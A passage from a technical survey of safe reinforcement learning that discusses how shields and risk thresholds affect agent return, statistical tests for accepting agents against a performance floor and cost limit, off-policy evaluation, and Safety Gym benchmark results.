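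Shields that learn their model from data have this problem early on, when they have little data. If the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested such shields in five small environments with 100 runs per setting. In one environment, called gravity, an agent collects rewards at checkpoints close to a gravity well that may drag it in. With a robust learned shield, the average return was 8.27 and 4.0% of episodes were unsafe. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the average return was 19.86 and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. Uncertainty about the model therefore more than halved the return and barely improved safety.

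Caution can even reduce safety. In a task where the agent had to avoid another aircraft, the robust shield kept it on a familiar, fairly safe route because untried alternatives looked riskier than they were. Updating the shield can also disrupt learning, since each update changes which actions the agent can take. Return dropped after the first update in three of the five environments, then recovered as the agent adapted.

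In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) consider robots whose friction or mass changes between episodes. Their shield infers the current dynamics from recent movements and widens its safety margin when its predictions have been poor. They report that it trades off return and safety better than the comparison methods on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They also prove that the safety term they add in training doesn't change which policy is best among those that never violate the safety constraints. The proof doesn't cover the return lost when the shield blocks harmless actions.

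### Short look-ahead can make a shield too lax or too strict

Many shields check only a limited number of steps ahead, usually to save computing time. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested a shield on a two-player version of the game Snake and found that computing time grew exponentially with the number of steps checked. Checking 17 steps always took less than a second, while checking close to 30 took more than ten seconds on average.

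If the shield looks for danger, a shorter look-ahead finds less of it and blocks fewer actions. The adaptive shields show the effect:

| Steps checked | Gravity: return | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: return | Crossroads: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
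| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. A shield that looked 75 or fewer steps ahead still let the agent take the dangerous road. Looking 100 steps ahead removed the danger but reduced the return by 46%. An engineer who compared the shields only by return would therefore choose one that left the agent in danger.

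Some shields instead check for a way back to safety, and a short look-ahead has the opposite effect on them, making them more restrictive. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) accepts an action only if it can predict with high confidence, from a learned model, that a backup controller could afterwards return the system to a region where it can stay safe indefinitely. If the controller has only a few steps to do this, the shield rejects actions from which the controller could have recovered given more time. Beyond a certain length, extra steps make no difference because the controller itself becomes the limit. A weak controller can recover from few states, so the shield remains restrictive even if it predicts the controller's behaviour perfectly.

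### Uncertain positions and short deadlines

A shield may also intervene because the agent can't observe its exact state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, the shield keeps a list of every state the agent might be in and blocks any action that could be disastrous in one of them. In a maze with hidden traps, an unshielded agent could be in any of several squares. For its first move, it rated going south at 784 and the next best option at 733. It went south twice and hit a trap, which carried a penalty of 1,000. By the agent's rough estimate, avoiding the risky first move would have given up only 51 points.

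The list of possibilities the shield must guard against shrinks when the agent gathers information. For example, an agent escaping a faster robot can scan the whole grid instead of moving. The shield also considers only which transitions are possible, not how probable they are, so it blocks an action with a tiny chance of collision just as it blocks one likely to cause a collision. This is correct if collisions are banned, but too strict if the requirement only limits their probability.

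In the same study, a shielded agent did worse than an unshielded one when episodes were short. A rover has to cross a grid without running out of energy, and its movements are uncertain. When it is about to stray too far from a charging station, the shield makes it turn back and recharge, so it may need several attempts to cross. In very short episodes, the shielded rover never reached the goal, while the unshielded rover took the risk and reached it within 13 steps in many but not all episodes. The unshielded rover's advantage faded in longer episodes because the shielded rover had more chances for its movements to turn out well.

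Suppose each safe attempt takes ten steps and succeeds 30% of the time. The rover then arrives in 30% of ten-step episodes and 97% of hundred-step episodes. The loss would be severe for an owner who needs fast deliveries, but almost zero for one who needs them by the end of the day. Much of the loss probably comes from the ban on running out of energy rather than from a fault in the shield, since any rover that never takes that risk also has to turn back.

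### What happens when the shield keeps overriding the agent

An agent that learned without a shield may keep proposing an action the shield has just rejected, so the robot chatters without making progress. Oh and colleagues mention this as one reason engineers expect shields to reduce performance. They propose training with the shield on. Time lost to chattering then lowers the agent's return during training, so the best policy with the shield on avoids chattering wherever doing so increases the return.

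Training can't help if the shield is always in control. On a simulated hopping robot, Goodall found that the shield intervened on every step. The robot collected 1,000 points, all for staying upright for 1,000 steps and none for moving forwards. The backup controller was balancing the robot, and the learned policy had no influence on the result. This robot would meet a performance floor set at a return of 1,000, but not one based on distance travelled.

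### Setting the risk threshold

When no action is perfectly safe, a shield needs a threshold for how much risk to allow. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as

$$
\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,p_{\min}(s')
$$

where *p*_min(*s*′) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from the next state onwards. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a chosen threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows only the least risky ones. The definition assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, which a reward-seeking agent may not do, so the threshold isn't a cap on the risk of the whole episode.

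Raising the threshold never removes an action from the permitted set, so the best return under the shield can only rise or stay the same, but the agent may violate the safety rule more often. How much the return can rise depends on whether the task rewards risk. Snake does, because a player may have to pass close to its opponent to reach an apple. A shield that blocked any action with a risk above 0.01 led to slightly lower rewards in training than one with a threshold of 0.5, because the stricter shield made the snake skip some apples, which gave its opponent time to finish first.

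The difference had disappeared by the time the researchers tested finished agents from a second Snake experiment. Each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one. With the shield on, an agent trained with penalties for blocked actions and a threshold of 0.01 won 919 games, and one trained with the same penalties and a threshold of 0.5 won 925. A difference of six games in a thousand is well within chance, so there is no evidence that the looser shield produced a better player.

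Pranger and Könighofer compared shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a grid where an agent may slip into lava. Over five runs, agents with either shield earned high rewards early in training and had few violations. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Falling in carries a penalty of 1 and reaching the goal earns 1, so the task already rewards caution and a strict threshold lowers the reward little.

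A threshold relative to the safest action adapts to dangerous situations. One version in the Snake study allows any action whose risk is at most 1/δ times the lowest available. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the minimum risk. But if one action has no risk, the limit is zero, and the shield blocks every action with any risk, even one in a million.

Thresholds are also coarse. In the delivery robot example, a threshold either bans the short route or allows it on every trip, so none gives the best safe return of 8. *ProSh* gives a similar example with two actions, where the best policy within the limit takes the risky action half the time, but a classic shield always blocks it.

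The ProSh shield works on the agent's probabilities instead. If the proposed mixture of actions has an expected cost above the current budget, the shield mixes in the action it considers safest until the expected cost fits. Ignoring discounting, the share of the safest action is

$$
w=\frac{\text{proposed cost}-\text{budget}}{\text{proposed cost}-\text{lowest cost}}
$$

If the delivery robot proposes the short route on every trip, *w* = (0.1 − 0.05)/(0.1 − 0) = 0.5. The shield sends it along the long route on half its trips, and the return is 8. ProSh proves that shields of this kind preserve the best safe return in deterministic environments if the cost estimates are exact.

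### Recovery-based shields compared with constrained training

Goodall compared the recovery-based shield with DMPS, an earlier shield, and with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, over five runs per task. Both shields kept every test episode safe at the end of training. The table gives the share of safe episodes in brackets for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

| Task | Recovery-based shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
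|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with a target speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| One-dimensional road | 23.0 | 22.8 | 22.9 (97.4%) | 22.9 (0%) |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

On the road task, the shield removed all violations without lowering the return. On the obstacle course, PPO-Lagrangian achieved a 49% higher return than the recovery-based shield but was never safe, so its return is a poor estimate of what a safe agent could achieve.

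The loss on cart-pole is harder to justify. The agent earns reward by moving the cart at a set speed without letting the pole fall, and the shielded agent earned a fifth of CPO's return. CPO kept 98% of its episodes safe, so most of the gap is probably not due to safety. The backup controller steers towards a fixed balance point, which may make it a poor test of how far a moving cart can safely go. DMPS earned twice as much with no violations, but it used an exact model of the dynamics and ran without the disturbances and sensor noise that the other shield faced.

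By Goodall's count, the recovery-based shield had the highest return among methods that were always safe on seven of ten tasks. Two of the seven are ties, including the hopping robot task, in which the shield's backup controller balanced the robot throughout. On a third, an obstacle course, the shield scored 4.69 and DMPS scored 4.28, but the standard errors are larger than either score.

### When a shield raises return

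Early in training, an agent acts almost at random, and a shield can keep it going long enough to find a reward. In the maze with hidden traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield. With the shield, it couldn't crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps, so shielded agents could learn from success much sooner.

Part of the shield's benefit could have come from the information it gives the agent about which actions are safe. The researchers tested this by giving an unshielded agent lists of the possible states and the actions the shield would have allowed. A shielded agent with only the basic observations still did far better. Early in training, blocking unsafe actions evidently helps an agent more than identifying the safe ones for it.

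The improvement can last beyond the early stages. In the first Snake experiment, an agent with a shield won 96 of 100 games, while an agent without one won 54. In the second, adding a shield to an agent that had trained without one raised its wins from 870 to 913 in 1,000 games. A collision loses the game, so enforcing the safety rule against collisions also helps the agent win.

A conservative shield does little harm to performance when the task leaves plenty of safe routes. In another of Pranger and Könighofer's tests, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The shield was designed for an opponent that always made the move worst for the agent, although the real one followed a fixed route. This pessimism could have made the task impossible, but the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture.

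A shield helps only a little when danger isn't what makes the task hard. In the escape task, agents moving at random reached the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. Trained agents did only slightly better with the shield, because it rarely blocked anything and the actions it did block would seldom have led to a collision.

### Is the trade-off a misconception?

A shield doesn't have to reduce an agent's return below that of the best safe policy, so Oh and colleagues are right, about shields as a method, to call it a misconception that enforcing safety inevitably limits performance. But they haven't shown that requiring safety never lowers return. Under their theorem, the best safe policy can still earn much less than the unconstrained optimum. The theorem also doesn't cover a shield that is merely close to perfect. They recommend a "sufficiently permissive" filter,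 but they don't prove how much return a filter loses if it wrongly blocks, say, 1% of safe actions, which might include the only way to the goal.

The gravity environment suggests how large the two kinds of loss can be. The unshielded agent returned 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the return was 10.49 lower and the share of unsafe episodes fell to 4.5%. With the learned shield, the return fell by another 11.59, while the share of unsafe episodes barely changed. The first loss came with a large gain in safety, and much of that loss may be unavoidable. The second loss, slightly more than half the total, is the kind that a better shield can remove, according to Oh and colleagues' theorem.

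## Testing whether an agent meets both the floor and the limit

Averages from a few training runs don't settle whether an agent meets its performance floor *F* and its cost limit *d*, because a few more runs would give different averages. A cautious owner accepts the agent only if a lower confidence bound on its return clears the floor and an upper confidence bound on its cost stays within the limit:

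$$
\bar R-t\,\frac{s_R}{\sqrt n}\;\ge\;F\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar C+t\,\frac{s_C}{\sqrt n}\;\le\;d
$$

Here *R̄* and *C̄* are the average return and cost over *n* seeds, and *s_R* and *s_C* are the standard deviations between seeds. The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t-distribution and is 1.833 for ten seeds and 95% confidence. If the scores are roughly normal, the lower bound will exceed the true expected return in 5% of repeated experiments, and the upper bound will fall below the true expected cost just as often.

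### Three agents on one task

Spoor and colleagues tested three ways of setting λ on PointCircle1, with ten seeds and a limit of 25. Their results show how the rule works. The floor of 40 is only an example.

| λ | Return (mean ± SD) | Lower bound | Cost (mean ± SD) | Upper bound | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 45.16 ± 1.06 | 44.5 | 4.75 ± 3.93 | 7.0 | Yes |
| Gradient ascent | 41.80 ± 10.25 | 35.9 | 19.94 ± 7.73 | 24.4 | No, return |
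| PID | 46.10 ± 0.96 | 45.5 | 23.37 ± 6.63 | 27.2 | No, cost |

Only the fixed λ agent passes the decision rule, although all three agents meet both the floor and the limit on average. Someone comparing only the averages would accept all three and probably pick PID for its return.

The other two haven't been shown to be unacceptable either. Gradient ascent's return has an upper bound of 47.7, and PID's cost has a lower bound of 19.5, so the true values could lie on either side of the thresholds. The owner can collect more data or choose the agent that has already passed.

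Gradient ascent would also fail the cost test at a stricter confidence level. Drug regulators usually ask for 97.5% confidence in one-sided tests, which raises the multiplier to 2.262 and the cost bound to 25.5, just over the limit.

The fixed λ had an advantage because Spoor and colleagues chose it after their 250-run sweep. Their total run count includes separate runs for the chosen value, so its score probably isn't just the luckiest result of the sweep. Still, the sweep counts toward the compute needed to produce that agent. The chosen λ also missed its target, giving a cost of 4.75 when it was meant to give one near 25. The miss was harmless on this task, but on Ant the same procedure gave a cost of 506 against a target of 400.

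### Why a non-significant difference proves nothing

Suppose the floor is relative, and the owner wants an agent that returns about as much as the PID agent. Failing to find a statistically significant difference does not show that the two agents perform equally well, though it is a common mistake to conclude that it does. Gradient ascent returns 4.30 less than PID, and a standard t-test gives a p-value of about 0.22, far from significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from −3.0 to 11.6, so the data are compatible with anything from a small gain to losing a quarter of the return.

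The mistake is common in medicine too. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* reports that Greene and colleagues examined 88 medical reports that investigated or concluded equivalence, and 59 claimed it after a test for superiority found no significant difference. With few enough seeds, such a test will find no significant loss from almost any safety mechanism.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The owner first chooses a margin *M*, the largest acceptable loss relative to the reference policy π_b, and then tests

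$$
H_0:\;J_r(\pi_b)-J_r(\pi)\ge M\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\;J_r(\pi_b)-J_r(\pi)<M
$$

The agent passes if an upper confidence bound on its loss is below the margin *M*. If *M* is 2, gradient ascent fails, because the 95% confidence bound on its loss is 10.3, about five times the margin. The fixed-λ agent returns 0.94 less than PID, but the bound on its loss is 1.7, so it passes. An ordinary two-sided significance test would not distinguish the two agents, because both losses just miss significance.

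Sloppy experiments make non-inferiority tests easier to pass, a weakness that superiority tests don't share. Such experiments lack what the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) calls assay sensitivity, the ability of a trial to detect a difference that exists. If training is so short that neither the baseline nor the safe agent learns the task, their returns will be close, and the safe agent will look non-inferior.

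The guideline's ideal remedy is to add a third group of patients who receive a placebo, but this is often unethical. The equivalent in a simulator is a policy that stands still or acts at random, which takes almost no effort to run. If the baseline doesn't clearly beat that policy, the comparison is worthless regardless of the interval. This may have been the case with the box-pushing baselines that earned almost no reward.

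The agency also objects to choosing a margin merely because a trial of feasible size could achieve it. If an owner can tolerate a loss of 2 but can only run enough seeds to rule out a loss of 10, the experiment can't show whether the loss is tolerable. The agency doesn't let a sponsor widen the margin in advance on the expectation that a drug will be safer. The sponsor has to demonstrate that advantage, for instance by meeting a separate requirement. The decision rule for agents likewise tests safety separately, with its own bound.

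### Two requirements, one error rate

The agent has to pass both tests, so they don't need the correction usually made for the extra chance of error when running more than one. If the agent's true return is below the floor, the owner can accept it only if it passes the return test by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass the cost test as well can only lower that figure. The same reasoning applies if the true cost is too high, or if both requirements are unmet. The probability of accepting an unacceptable agent is therefore at most 5%, however return and cost are correlated.

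The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, takes the same position on drugs that must succeed on every primary measure. Requiring an agent to pass both tests lowers power, the probability of accepting an agent that is good enough. If each test has 80% power and the two are independent, such an agent passes both only 64% of the time. Giving each test 90% power raises this to 81%. The FDA rejects loosening each test to make up for the lost power.

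Testing several agents and accepting any that passes does require a correction. If ten unacceptable agents each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of agents tested. For the three agents in the table, this raises the multiplier to about 2.51. The fixed-λ agent still passes easily, with a return of at least 44.3 and a cost of at most 7.9. Gradient ascent's cost bound rises to 26.1, so it now fails both tests.

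### How many seeds the test needs

If the true mean lies a distance Δ on the right side of a threshold, and *s* is the standard deviation between seeds, a one-sided test at 95% confidence has 80% power with about

$$
n\approx\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2
$$

seeds. Gradient ascent's average return of 41.8 is 1.8 above the floor, and its standard deviation is 10.25, so it would need about 200 seeds. At Spoor and colleagues' 23 core-hours per run, that is 4,600 core-hours for one agent on one task. PID would need about 100 seeds to show that its mean cost of 23.37 is below 25.

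Both figures assume that the observed averages are the true ones. Gradient ascent's average has a standard error of 3.2, so the gap of 1.8 is very uncertain. If the true mean were 43, about 70 seeds would be enough, but if it were below 40, more seeds would only make the failure clearer. Finding out why the returns vary so much would probably be a better use of the money, since halving the standard deviation cuts the required number of seeds to a quarter.

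Comparing an agent with a trained baseline takes roughly twice as many seeds per group as comparing it with a fixed threshold, because both averages are noisy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for language models, estimates that with the variation it measured, showing a 5-point improvement takes 16 seeds per group and showing a 2-point improvement takes about a hundred.

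A constrained method that works perfectly aims for a cost of exactly *d*, where the return is highest, but an agent whose true cost is exactly *d* passes the cost test only 5% of the time. The owner therefore has to train the agent under a tighter limit. With ten seeds and PID's standard deviation of 6.63, a good chance of passing requires a true cost of about 19. Spoor and colleagues also raise the possibility of stricter training limits, because even methods with a safe average can produce individual runs that violate the limit. The extra margin reduces the return only slightly where the trade-off curve is flat, but may push it below the floor where the curve is steep.

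### Training runs and episodes

The calculations so far treat each training run as one observation, which is right for judging a training method. An owner who deploys a single finished agent needs to judge that agent, whose score varies only from episode to episode. Training runs that produced other agents don't measure it directly.

If *σ_seed* is the standard deviation of true performance between trained agents, *σ_ep* is the standard deviation between episodes of one agent, and each of *n* agents runs *m* test episodes, then

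$$
\text{Var}(\bar R)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{nm}
$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 between agents and 20 between episodes of the same agent, with ten agents and 100 episodes each. The standard error of the overall mean is then 3.2. Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent observations would give 0.7, which is far too small. Running 10,000 episodes per agent would barely reduce the standard error, because almost all the uncertainty comes from having only ten agents.

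For one deployed agent, the standard error is *σ_ep*/√*m*, so the owner can reduce it by running more episodes. If the agent's true cost is 23 and the standard deviation between episodes is 20, about 620 episodes, which are easy to run in a simulator, give 80% power to show that the cost is below 25.

An owner can also train ten agents, pick the most promising and test only that one, provided the test uses new episodes. Gradient ascent could therefore produce an acceptable agent even though the method as a whole fails the test. But an owner who retrains at every site, or every month, uses a new agent each time. Even a good average across ten agents isn't enough in that case, because each site gets a single agent, which may perform worse than the average.

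*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends tolerance intervals for this purpose. A tolerance interval covers a stated share of individual agents, say 90%, with a stated confidence. It stays wide if the agents differ, whereas a confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards zero width as runs accumulate. The owner can use the largest observed cost as an upper bound, but needs 29 runs for it to cover 90% of future agents with 95% confidence. With ten runs, the confidence is only 65%.

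### Skewed results, bootstraps and the interquartile mean

The t bounds assume roughly normal returns, but gradient ascent's may be far from normal. For example, nine runs at 45.0 and one at 12.6 would produce exactly its average and standard deviation. The other two methods average 45 and 46, so it is quite plausible that gradient ascent usually works and occasionally fails badly.

The bootstrap does not assume that scores are normally distributed. It draws *n* scores from the observed ones with replacement, averages them, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the 5th percentile of those averages as the lower bound. For the nine good runs and one bad one, this gives 35.3, close to the t bound of 35.9.

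Neither method can account for failures that don't appear in the sample. If one training run in ten fails, a sample of ten seeds has a 35% chance of containing no failures, and both bounds are then near 45. Patterson and colleagues found such a case when they trained DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, to cross a simple map with puddles. About 5% of runs did very badly, so a sample of ten had a 60% chance of missing them all. In their example, the t interval and the bootstrap interval both missed the true mean. Bootstrap intervals were accurate with about 20 runs, and the estimate of the mean was good with 30.

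Very small samples can make results look more precise than they are. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with 20 seeds. With only two of those seeds, the typical interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side, and with three it extended about 40%. On two tasks, though, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first runs gave similar results by chance.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed two tools that many researchers now use. The stratified bootstrap resamples runs separately within each task, then computes an overall score from all of them. A benchmark of 26 games with ten runs each therefore supplies 260 scores. The interquartile mean (IQM) discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than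 the mean, and its confidence intervals are much narrower than the median's.

The bootstrap and the interquartile mean (IQM) are better suited to comparing algorithms over many tasks than to deciding about one agent on one task. With a single task, there are no other tasks to pool results from, and Agarwal and colleagues say that the bootstrap is less useful in that case when runs are few. The IQM can be misleading. For gradient ascent's ten hypothetical runs, it drops the two best and two worst and averages the middle six, which gives 45.0 and hides the failure. Researchers do use the IQM on single tasks; *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, averages the middle five of nine seeds. That describes typical performance well enough, but a test of whether expected return meets a floor has to include the bad runs.

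Patterson and colleagues advise using the bootstrap by default and switching to t intervals if a plot of the scores looks roughly normal. They consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and warn that even 30 can be too few when results are heavily skewed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also favours bootstrap intervals for combined scores, with a correction when a study makes many comparisons.

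Agarwal and colleagues recommend that researchers report intervals instead of pass-or-fail significance tests. That is good advice for a paper, but a robot's owner has to decide whether to switch it on. Publishing the bounds alongside the decision serves both purposes, because a reader with a different floor can check the bounds against it.

### Rare failures

An average cost bound gives little information about events too rare to appear in the test. If an agent completes *m* independent episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*), or roughly 3/*m*. Three hundred episodes without a failure therefore give a bound of about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one failure occurs, reaching 0.1% takes around 4,700 episodes.

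The same arithmetic applies to training runs. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), some variants reached a specified stage of the task with all 50 seeds, but the 95% interval for the probability that a new seed would do so had a lower bound of 92.9%.

When cost is a quantity rather than a yes-or-no event, the owner can put the upper bound on a tail measure, such as the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. That would catch an agent like the CPO agent on PointGoal1, which met its limit only on average. The estimate uses only a tenth of the episodes directly, so it needs many more episodes than an ordinary average does.

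Engineers sometimes count near misses together with collisions to get enough events. The FDA allows combined measures of this kind but warns in its guidance that the least serious component may account for most of the effect. A shield could halve near misses while slightly increasing collisions, and the combined count would still fall. Engineers who combine the two should also report collisions separately.

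### How the test goes wrong

Picking the best checkpoint is probably the easiest way to spoil the test. Training software saves many versions of an agent, and the highest score among them is partly luck. If 20 equally good checkpoints each run ten episodes and the standard deviation between episodes is 20 points, the best will look about 12 points better than it is. Some algorithms' scores also vary a lot late in training. In the *Temporal-Causal Inference* experiments, the standard deviation of a DQN agent's return over its last 20 checkpoints was typically between 5 and 21 points, depending on the variant and task.

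Agarwal and colleagues showed that reporting an agent's best evaluation can distort comparisons. The published results for CURL, an Atari-playing agent, used its maximum score across evaluations, while those for an older agent called DER used its final score. DER did far better than CURL when it was scored the same way. Owners can choose a checkpoint however they like if they then test it on fresh episodes. Similarly, Patterson and colleagues recommend using new seeds to retest settings chosen in a sweep.

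Setting the floor after seeing the results makes the test meaningless. For example, gradient ascent passes both requirements if the floor is 35. Adding seeds until the agent passes has a similar effect, because each extra check of the results is another chance to pass by luck. The floor, limit, confidence level, number of seeds and choice of checkpoint should all be in writing before the test begins.

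Tuning only one agent distorts comparisons with a baseline. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clip setting on the box-pushing task, three safe methods overtook a rival method, FOCOPS. A poorly tuned baseline also makes non-inferiority easy to show. An absolute floor avoids this problem because whether an agent meets it doesn't depend on how well its rivals were tuned.

A statistically sound test can still measure the wrong conditions. Spoor and colleagues averaged their scores over the last 5% of training, while the policies were still changing, so an owner should freeze the chosen policy and test it again. Episode length also affects the results. Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm on a task where a weak car must rock its way up a hill, and ended episodes after 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. The shortest cut-off made performance look much better and less variable, because it hid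 how long some agents stayed stuck. Short episodes also leave less time for unsafe steps to add up. If 4% of an agent's steps are unsafe, it averages 20 unsafe steps in a 500-step test, which meets a limit of 25, but 40 in a 1,000-step shift, which exceeds it. Confidence bounds cover only sampling error, so running more seeds doesn't correct for differences between the simulator and the warehouse, such as a more slippery floor.

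### Agents that cannot be run freely

Sometimes nobody can run the new agent for hundreds of test episodes, because it doses patients or drives on public roads and no simulator is good enough. Off-policy evaluation estimates the new agent's return and cost from records of another policy, usually the one in use. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) points out that the owner needs a lower bound on return with a known level of confidence before deployment, not just a high estimate. For the joint rule, the owner also needs an upper bound on cost from the same records.

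Suppose the delivery robot has made 400 trips under its current controller, 100 of them by the short route, and has had ten collisions, all on that route. The owner is considering a policy that would take the short route on 30% of trips. Using the weighting described earlier, each recorded short trip counts 0.3/0.25 = 1.2 times, and each long trip 0.7/0.75 = 0.93 times. The estimated return is 7.2, with a lower bound of 7.0. The estimated collision rate is 1.2 × 10/400 = 0.03 per trip, with an upper bound of 0.045. The lower bound on return is above the floor of 6.5 and the upper bound on collisions is below the limit of 0.05, so the owner can accept the policy before the robot makes any trips with it.

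A policy that took the short route on half of trips would have a higher estimated return, 8, but its collision bound is 0.076. It therefore fails the test, even though its true collision rate equals the limit and it is the best safe policy.

These bounds rely on a normal approximation, which is unreliable with only ten collisions. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) notes that Thomas and colleagues call policies that pass this kind of t-test "semi-safe", because the test's assumptions may be false. Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that trips are independent and that the weighted costs lie in a known range. It gives an upper bound of 0.10 for the 30% policy, which is more than twice the bound from the normal approximation and would rule the policy out. For problems with a single decision per episode, *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020)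 uses a related but tighter inequality that accounts for the observed variance.

Longer episodes are much harder, because the weights multiply: 20 decisions, each 1.2 times as likely under the new policy, give one recorded episode a weight of 38. Researchers have several ways round this:

- *Bootstrapping with Models* learns a model of the environment from resampled records and runs the new policy in the model. This avoids large weights, but the estimate inherits any error in the model.
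- *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) starts from a model's prediction and uses weighted records to correct it. A good model leaves little to correct, so large weights do less damage.
- *CoinDICE* (2020) estimates how much more or less often the new policy would encounter each situation, and computes lower and upper bounds directly from that.

The doubly robust paper also tested a decision rule on a simulated car. The rule used records held back from training to compute a lower bound on each candidate policy's value. It then chose the candidate with the highest bound, or kept the old policy if no bound exceeded that policy's value. Less cautious bounds led to more reward in this experiment because most of the candidates were good. This result doesn't justify loosening the bounds in a hospital, where one bad policy could do serious harm.

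No method can supply evidence that the records don't contain. If the current controller has never taken the short route, its records contain no evidence about collisions there, and any estimate depends entirely on the model. Records from a shielded controller have the same gap wherever the shield blocked an action. In either case, the owner can introduce the new policy in stages. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes a procedure that, like safe policy improvement, limits the chance of adopting a policy that performs below a chosen floor. The paper repeats the procedure as new records come in, using each policy's records to evaluate the next. An owner who also has a safety limit would have to add a test of that limit at every stage.

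## What the benchmarks have found

In published benchmarks, the performance loss ranges from nothing to almost the whole return, sometimes for the same robot. Many of the largest losses shrink with a different algorithm or a better implementation of the same one. Others have barely changed since researchers first measured them, mainly on tasks where the safety rule restricts the same behavior that earns reward.

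### Safety Gym in 2019

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on 18 Safety Gym tasks, with three seeds per task and a cost limit of 25. The tasks combine three robots (the simple Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo), three activities (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two levels, with much denser hazards on level 2 than on level 1. The table shows average return as a share of unconstrained PPO's, and the last column shows CPO's violation with PPO's set to 1.

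| Tasks | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | CPO's violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Level 1 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Level 2 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Point | 0.35 | 0.57 | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| Car | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Doggo | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

The two Lagrangian methods kept violations to at most about 0.05 in every row. The top row shows a performance loss of about three quarters, but the other rows don't support generalizing from it.

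Doggo makes up a third of the average. Unconstrained agents learned to walk with it and earned high returns, while the Lagrangian agents earned almost nothing. Ray and colleagues say that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe locomotion, so the low returns reflect a failure to learn. Without Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's average rises to 36% and TRPO-Lagrangian's to 47%.

On the Point tasks, replacing PPO-Lagrangian with TRPO-Lagrangian raised the retained return from 35% to 57% and slightly reduced the violation. The tasks and the limit were the same, so roughly 22 points of PPO-Lagrangian's loss came from the algorithm. Better tuning might have recovered more, because Ray and colleagues tuned by hand and warned readers not to treat their results as the best each algorithm could do.

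On the Point tasks, however, comparison with PPO understates the loss, because PPO was a weak baseline there. TRPO did better, and TRPO-Lagrangian kept only about 39% of TRPO's return. The 2019 figures therefore measure how much return a few hand-tuned algorithms earned within the safety requirement, not how much the requirement itself takes away.

CPO exceeded the safety limit, so its high returns don't show that meeting the limit would reduce performance only slightly. On level 1, it earned 95% of PPO's return but exceeded the limit by three quarters as much as PPO did. On the Doggo tasks, it exceeded the limit by more than PPO, which ignores safety, and earned about half as much return.

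### Two tasks followed through newer code

In 2023, Ji and colleagues carried the Safety Gym tasks over to Safety-Gymnasium, kept the limit at 25, and released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. They checked SafePO against OpenAI's 2019 code and other public implementations on ten tasks. *On-Policy Algorithms*, a results page for the related library OmniSafe, gives returns for 16 constrained methods at the same limit.

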